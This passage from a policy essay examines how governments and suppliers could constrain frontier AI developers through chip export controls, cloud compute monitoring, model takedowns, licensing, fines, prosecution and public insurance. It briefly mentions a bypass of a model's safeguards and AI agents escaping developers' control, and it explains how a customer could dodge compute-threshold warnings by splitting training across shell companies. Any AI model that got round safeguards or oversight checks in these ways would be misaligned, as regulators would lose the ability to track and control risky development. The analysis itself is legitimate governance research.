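In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, software and fake luxury goods in their study. A seller could replace a web address in minutes, but arranging a new bank account took days or weeks. Trademark owners then began reporting sellers' accounts to Visa and Mastercard, which could fine the banks. In *Priceless* (2012), Damon McCoy and colleagues found that persistent complaints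 badly disrupted sellers of counterfeit software.

Cryptocurrency has since given criminals a way to avoid banks, but they usually need an exchange to turn it into ordinary money. A dispersed AI network that pays its participants in tokens has the same weakness. If the main exchanges refused to trade its token, people with expensive chips would have less reason to join, although unpaid volunteers would be unaffected.

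### Which developers depend on suppliers?

Frontier developers need different things from other people, so no tool reaches all of them.

| Tool | Very rich individual | Shell company | State programme | Dispersed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Only when building abroad | Yes, if sellers identify the real buyer | Yes, unless the state can make enough chips itself | Only if members abroad need new chips |
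| Identity checks by cloud companies | Only when renting | Yes, if it rents | Rarely, because it can own its data centres | Yes for rented machines, no for members' own |
| Refusal by banks and exchanges | Rarely | Yes, if it sells to the public | Rarely | Yes, if it pays participants |
| Removal by hosting sites | Only if the weights are public | Only if the weights are public | Only if the weights are public | Yes, until copies spread |
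| Purchasing bans | Yes, if the buyer is important enough | Yes, if it has customers to lose | Only for commercial suppliers | Rarely, because it has little to sell |

### Controlling the supply of chips

Chips meet the condition of having few suppliers better than DNA does. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Ansari adds that computing is easier to control than data or algorithms because large sites are visible, governments can deny access to chips, and officials can count the operations they perform.

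Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export AI chips above certain performance limits to China. It also restricts exports of the machines for making such chips. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, a chip for China that fell within the limits. The United States banned the H800 a year later, but DeepSeek was still able to train DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of them. But in December 2025 President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. A government that earns money from sales may be less willing to stop them.

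The controls also provide no way to check what happens after a sale. According to Ansari, officials would need to know who is using the chips, whether somebody has moved them through a third country, and whether a banned customer is renting them from a cloud company. Location checks would help with smuggling, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require them on exported chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software for locating its chips, but the software was optional, so smugglers presumably wouldn't use it.

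The Chinese developer Zhipu shows how much a restricted company can still do. The United States put it on the Entity List in January 2025, so sellers need a licence to supply it with American technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, describes the model Zhipu released in September 2026. An American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Zhipu might have achieved this sooner with unlimited American chips, but being on the list clearly did not stop it.

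Domestic chips are the main substitute for imported ones. In June 2025 an American official, Jeffrey Kessler, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sold. But if each Huawei chip did half as much useful work as the chips in the treaty example, 200,000 of them could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days. Export controls can therefore leave a country's companies short of computing power without stopping its government from using the available chips for one large project.

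Export controls also encourage Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, which gives it money to improve its chips. But China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so lifting them would not necessarily make it abandon that goal. The restrictions on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run than those on chips, because a country that can make plenty of good chips doesn't need foreign suppliers.

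### Checking who rents computers

A developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. American export rules mainly restrict shipping chips, and Chinese companies have legally used advanced chips in data centres outside China. Cloud companies could check large customers much as banks do, by finding out who owns and runs the business and what it wants the computers for. According to Ansari, President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a precedent by calling for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

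Ansari also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that would let cloud companies watch for large training runs without looking at a customer's data or code. They would count each customer's hours of chip time and issue a warning at some fraction of the legal threshold. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A warning at one-tenth of that threshold would come after 700,000 hours, or about a month with 1,000 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, the customer would already have spent about $2 million, so few universities or small companies would trigger it.

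A customer could avoid the warning by dividing the work equally among 11 companies it owned. To detect this, cloud companies would have to send their counts to a regulator that could add them up, and the regulator would need to know that the 11 companies had the same owner. Some cloud companies would also be in countries that did not take part.

### Removing published models

Most people who want open weights get them from a few websites, such as Hugging Face, the best known. A hosting site can remove a model within minutes without finding its author or going to court, so removal is one of the few tools that directly affect an anonymous group.

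But people can move copies of a model just as quickly. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media found that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. The models remained easy to find despite the ban.

Even if a court ordered every major website to remove a model, people could still share it over file-sharing networks, where users download pieces directly from one another. In 2023 somebody leaked Meta's first Llama model that way, about a week after Meta had offered it to selected researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not retrieve those already on people's computers.

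Removal can still limit how many people use a dangerous model, particularly if it happens in the first few hours. It also makes it harder for a developer to distribute improved versions. Even after downloading one of the largest models, a person needs a powerful server to run it. A model with a trillion weights might need a server like those that trained Covenant-72B, which cost about $50 an hour to rent. Cloud companies could refuse to run a forbidden model, but they would have to inspect what their customers were doing, and a small change to the weights could make the model harder to recognise.

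Before releasing a very capable model, hosting sites could require the uploader to give a verified name and publish safety tests, and could delay downloads until somebody had read the tests. Honest developers would lose a few days. A group could avoid the delay by using a foreign site, but it would reach fewer people and miss the feedback that attracts many volunteers to open-source work.

### Refusing to buy

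Customers can also put pressure on developers. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report that described Zhipu's model. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they began investigating in April why American companies were using Chinese open-weight models and whether those companies had a good alternative.

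They found that companies chose the Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used such models for tasks such as customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The chairs' 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from work on federal contracts and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

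The House Homeland Security Committee compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for a $5 billion programme to replace it.

AI models could be harder to remove because a company can download one, train it further, rename it and sell it inside another product. The buyer may not know where the model came from. To find such a model, a federal contractor would have to ask each of its software suppliers, and they might have to ask theirs. The contractor would then need to choose a replacement, test it and rewrite any software that depended on the old model, which can take months. A bill of materials would make the search easier for new products but would not identify models that suppliers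 had already renamed.

The recommendation would give federal contractors a strong reason to stop using Chinese models, because they could otherwise lose government work. It would put much less pressure on the developers, because they give their weights away and, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, state funds and state-owned shareholders help the leading ones bear heavy losses. Criminals would also ignore a ban. The same report describes attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

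A ban based on nationality gives a developer no reason to be careful either, since better safety tests would not exempt its model. The government could instead buy only from developers that meet a published safety standard, as the DNA policy does with certified suppliers. Such a rule could also have influenced xAI when it was seeking federal contracts. But the chairs are worried about espionage and dependence on China as well as accidents, so a safety standard might not satisfy them.

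Buyers will also look for ways around a ban if they have no affordable alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The legislation could reduce dependence on China, but it would also make more open weights available, including to people who want to misuse them.

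### Should companies decide who may build AI?

Checks cost money and delay honest customers, but in biotechnology the benefits seem worth it. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on DNA screening. Free software also makes it easier for small suppliers to comply. The £3.50 estimate depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is, which nobody knows well, and there is no comparable figure for AI.

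The larger danger is that suppliers will refuse too many people. Suppose a supplier would earn $10,000 from each unusual order, and one in 1,000 customers placing such orders is dangerous. If the penalty for serving a dangerous customer is $50 million, the expected penalty is $50,000 per order, so the supplier will refuse them all. Start-ups and foreign researchers would probably suffer most, because their orders look less familiar. A legislature could reduce this problem by protecting suppliers that had carried out the required checks, even if a customer later caused harm.

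Private companies can also act for reasons that no court has examined. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue, although no court had found that it had broken the law. In 2013 Iceland's supreme court ordered a local payment company to resume processing the donations.

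Some suppliers compete with the AI developers they would be checking. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers, but also build their own models or hold shares in other developers. A cloud company with wide discretion could call a rival's training run suspicious and delay it, or use its questions to learn about the rival's plans. Requiring the company only to count chip-hours would be harder to abuse than asking it to judge whether a project is dangerous. It would report the count to a public regulator, which would decide what to do, give reasons, and answer to a court if the customer appealed.

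## What can governments do themselves through permits, prosecution and preparation for harm?

A government can also forbid developers to train or release a model without permission. Such a rule takes effect before anyone gets hurt, so it can stop a developer that could never pay damages. The government still has to find the developer and be able to make it obey.

China already requires each AI service offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it launches, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Developers had registered more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. The United States has no licensing law, but in the summer of 2026 its government began deciding when some companies could release their best models.

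### Licensing without a licensing law

President Donald Trump's official policy is voluntary testing. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

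Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from the company's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

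Officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter. The government never publicly described a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown prevented anything.

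Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos stayed restricted to approved American organisations. OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited for approval before releasing it widely.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, which Congress never authorised. The centre leans left and often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out in October that the government still had not published its testing framework, so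 the public did not know which models it covered.

Conner is right about the effect, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its main product overnight will probably treat a request as an order. But a normal licensing system has published standards and a way to appeal. Without them, a developer cannot tell which precautions would earn approval, and may conclude that staying on good terms with officials matters more than careful testing.

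The legal basis is also doubtful. Export rules cover the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a customer who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call that a release. Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but the rules do not treat ordinary software as released source code just because a skilled person might reconstruct the code. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's executive order also relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

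Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a clear law. Under an Atlantic Council proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already tests frontier models, would do the safety review, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after a written finding. Congress would see the evidence within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The council warns that companies will stop sharing information if anything they volunteer can trigger a ban.

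### Could the same order stop other developers?

Anthropic obeyed within hours, even though it thought the government was wrong. An order like this would also work on a very rich founder with an American laboratory, because it threatens the project rather than his fortune. A shell company could not ignore the order just because it had no money, since wilfully breaking export controls carries up to 20 years in prison and prosecutors can charge the people who run the company.

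A model is much harder to stop once its weights are published. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner the weights probably counts as a release, so Commerce's legal position is strongest just before publication. Afterwards it may have no case, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available. Courts might also treat weights as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers that question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing law. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

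Even a lawful ban would come too late for copies already on people's computers. Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews achieve little unless governments can ban the models that fail, but acknowledges that many people consider a ban on open weights unenforceable. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. However, officials can't send an order to a group without knowing who its members are.

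A foreign state does not need an American licence to train a model on its own chips, and a foreign company does not need one to publish its model. The day after the order against Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released an open model called GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a response to the order. Zhipu must have trained the model well before then, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and marketing. But customers who had just lost Fable did have an alternative.

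Governments also tend to exempt themselves from their own permit requirements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors but not the Navy's. A law requiring permits for frontier models would probably exempt military projects too, unless Congress insisted otherwise.

### Four laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. These laws mainly make large frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, but none of the three laws requires anyone to get permission.

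California's law starts to apply at 10²⁶ operations and puts its main duties on large developers, whose groups have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure. California can fine only the large developers, up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply once training a model takes 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market.

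| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Very rich individual | Escapes the main duties if his companies have little revenue | Escapes if he does not offer the model in Europe |
| Shell company | Escapes if its group is small or has given up formal control | Covered if it offers the model there, but may be unable to pay a fine |
| State programme | Outside, because a state cannot regulate federal or foreign government projects | Outside if the work is for military or national security purposes |
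| Dispersed group | Almost certainly outside, because it has too little revenue | Covered above 10²⁵ operations, if officials can find somebody to fine |

The revenue tests therefore leave out most of the developers that lawsuits cannot deter, even though having no customers does not make a developer's model safer. Legislators had a decent reason for the tests, since a university or a start-up would struggle with the paperwork.

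A $1 million fine hardly matters to a very rich developer, even if the laws cover him. To somebody with $400 billion, it is like one dollar to a person with $400,000. In the original example, the precaution, which cost $1 billion, was worth $800 million to him because he gave money only a quarter of its usual weight. A certain $1 million fine for skipping it would add only $250,000 to that value, so he would still decline. The European fine could be much more serious, since a company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion.

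A small fine can make a developer do something cheap, like publishing a plan, but it is less likely to make one report an accident that could lead to billions of dollars in claims. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's $1 million limit on fines applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They support the law anyway, because regulators and insurers would learn from the reports what goes wrong and which safeguards work. Cyber insurers lacked such data for two decades because companies didn't disclose most attacks.

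The Trump administration has tried both threats and reassurance to get companies to report AI incidents. In October its AI task force demanded immediate disclosure and said it would not tolerate delay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). In November it recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Easing liability could help with Ramakrishnan's worry that developers avoid learning about dangers because the records might be used against them.

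But a broad exemption would also leave victims with nobody to sue. American aviation has a narrower exemption. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake can avoid a penalty from the regulator, unless it involved an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly reward developers for reporting near misses while leaving them liable for any damage.

### When could a developer go to prison?

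A founder cannot pay to avoid a prison sentence like He Jiankui's, and the threat of prison is as serious for directors of a company with no assets as for directors of a rich one.

Trump said in September that the United States already had the means to regulate and prosecute AI companies (Jackson and Rozen, 2026, *Trump Dismisses AI Safety Alarm*). But there appears to be no federal offence written specifically for reckless AI development. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and does not mention developers whose models escape by accident. To charge those developers, prosecutors would have to rely on general offences.

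The main federal computer crime law punishes people who intentionally break into a computer and recklessly cause damage. A developer that did not know what its agents were doing would have a strong defence, because prosecutors have to prove that the break-in was intentional. If somebody died, a state could bring manslaughter charges. Many states also have an offence of reckless endangerment, which covers creating a serious danger even if nobody is hurt. This offence could in principle apply to a developer that ignored clear warnings before running a dangerous test, but a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the danger was real when no harm had occurred.

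Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. An overconfident founder who sincerely believes his model is safe doesn't meet that definition, though he may be the most dangerous developer. Internal emails could show that a founder did know about the risk, but proving it would be slow and uncertain.

Prosecutors can more easily convict a company than the people who run it. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. It paid a fine of about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and nobody went to prison.

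American food law is much stricter with executives. Two managers of an Iowa egg company, Jack and Peter DeCoster, were each sentenced to three months in jail over a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not prove they knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016 because the two had been in charge and could have prevented the problem. An equivalent AI offence would cover an overconfident founder. It might also drive careful people out of the top jobs, which is a good reason to keep the sentences short.

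A permit system would make prosecution easier still. Possessing certain dangerous pathogens without registering is already a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, whether or not anyone falls ill. If Congress made it a crime to train a model above some threshold without a permit, prosecutors would have to prove only that the defendant knowingly ran the training, not what he believed about the risk.

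The government must also have the defendant in custody, which is unlikely if he lives abroad or works for a foreign state. Anonymous volunteers are hard to arrest too, and if they only published weights, they would be harder to convict than the developers of Tornado Cash. A founder might appoint someone else as official head of the laboratory, so the offence should cover whoever gave the orders.

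### Reducing the damage

Some precautions work even if nobody finds the developer. Suppose the $500 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and better defences would reduce the damage by a tenth. Those defences are then worth $500 million, whether a billionaire, a government or a group of volunteers trained the model.

These defences hardly weaken deterrence. A firm with $20 billion loses all of it whether the harm is $500 billion or $450 billion. A company that could pay in full would still take the $1 billion precaution, which would save it $3.6 billion instead of $4 billion.

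Patching software is the obvious defence against a computer worm. Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse that companies can choose to join, which looks for software flaws, verifies them and decides which to fix first. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Delaying a powerful model's public release can give defenders time to find and repair flaws before criminals can use the model, but they get no such time if a foreign group publishes one without warning.

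Patches also have to be installed. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the worm appeared, but many hospitals had not installed it. Hospitals often delay because an update could disrupt a scanner or a patient record system. Governments may therefore do more good by paying for staff and replacement equipment than by finding more flaws.

Disease surveillance does a similar job for engineered pathogens. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 12 days sooner will have infected a sixteenth as many people. In 2022 British scientists detected poliovirus in London's sewage before doctors had found any cases of paralysis, and the government offered children in the city an extra vaccine dose.

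That programme tested for polio. A laboratory can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which might reveal an unexpected pathogen, but this costs more and produces many false alarms. Surveillance would also give little warning of something like anthrax, which does not spread from person to person. Early detection saves lives only if the government also has tests, protective equipment and a way to make vaccines quickly.

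### Paying the victims

A compensation fund can pay victims of an anonymous group or an immune government without a trial to decide who was at fault. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) examines funds for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents as possible models for AI harm that crosses borders. Tran also asks why taxpayers should pay for private companies' risks when the product is not clearly a public good, as vaccination is.

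A levy on the industry would answer part of that objection. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which Congress financed with a tax of a few cents a barrel, can pay for a clean-up when nobody knows who spilled the oil or when the polluter refuses to pay. The government can then try to recover the money from the polluter. An AI fund could charge developers by the amount of computing they used and pay people hurt by any model, even if no court could trace it.

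The tax on oil did not depend on how carefully a company transported it, so it compensated victims without making companies more careful. An AI levy based only on computing would have the same weakness. At $5 billion a year, the levy would also take a century to raise $500 billion, so a government would have to guarantee the rest.

### The government as insurer of last resort

The United States already guarantees private insurance against terrorism. Insurers stopped offering much of this cover after the attacks of September 2001, so the next year Congress promised to share the largest losses. Insurers must offer the cover and pay the first part of any claims. The government then pays most of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme. The House of Representatives has voted 373 to 15 to renew the programme, and a Senate committee has approved its own version, according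 to *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026).

Private insurers are now pulling back from insuring AI (Allen, 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government insure frontier developers directly. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

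Suppose a training run has a 1% chance of causing the $500 billion disaster. The fee would be $5 billion. Taking the $1 billion precaution would lower the chance to 0.2% and the fee to $1 billion, saving the developer $4 billion in fees. A firm with $20 billion would now take the precaution, although the threat of damages alone would justify spending only $160 million. Because the developer pays before any harm occurs, its incentive does not depend on whether a victim could win in court or whether the developer could pay the judgment.

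A shell company with $50 million could not pay the fee, so it could not legally train the model. The very rich individual who gives money a quarter of its usual weight would value the $4 billion saving at $1 billion, which is exactly what the precaution costs. A state programme would be paying its own treasury, and an anonymous group would not pay at all.

Somebody has to estimate the risk, and developers know the most about it but want a low fee. Trout would survey independent experts and developers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn a reward if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the group predicts that 20% will say a model's risk is above 1%, and 35% do, those people are rewarded.

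This encourages honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so they usually do best by answering truthfully. But it works only if they expect most others to be honest, and a developer could gain far more from a lower fee than from the reward. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Developers could still agree to understate one another's risks, so he would fine collusion heavily and make most of the survey's respondents independent experts.

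The harder problem is that nobody can check the answers. The method rewards honest opinions, but everybody could be wrong about a kind of accident that has never happened. If the experts put the chance of disaster at 0.1% and it is really 1%, the fee will be a tenth of what it should be. Even so, a rough public estimate before training would be more useful to a developer than a jury's guess after an accident.

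Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has much reason to fund.

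The government could start by estimating what an AI disaster would cost. For years it has required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. For example, officials could describe a worm that disabled hospitals in ten states and ask each insurer what it would have to pay. They would also need to ask about losses that insurers exclude, because otherwise the answers would mostly reflect how little AI damage insurers had agreed to cover.

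The exercise would help a government decide how much to spend on patches and how large a fund to promise. It would not show how likely the worm was, so a government could not use it alone to set Trout's fees. But it would be cheap, and a government could run it before anyone agreed on who should be liable.

The main objection to public insurance is that it can make developers less careful. Trout cites nuclear power, where the American government charged each plant a fee based on its maximum output. An operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. If every AI developer paid a flat $5 billion and the government covered all the damage, the firm with $20 billion would save nothing by taking the precaution, whereas it saves $160 million under ordinary liability.

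Trout replies that governments already insure developers without charging them, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a catastrophe. That is a good reason to collect a fee, but only if the fee falls when a developer becomes safer. Otherwise the government would do better to leave developers liable for as much as they can pay, and insure only the damage beyond that. Trout concedes that no fund would help after a disaster that destroyed the government.
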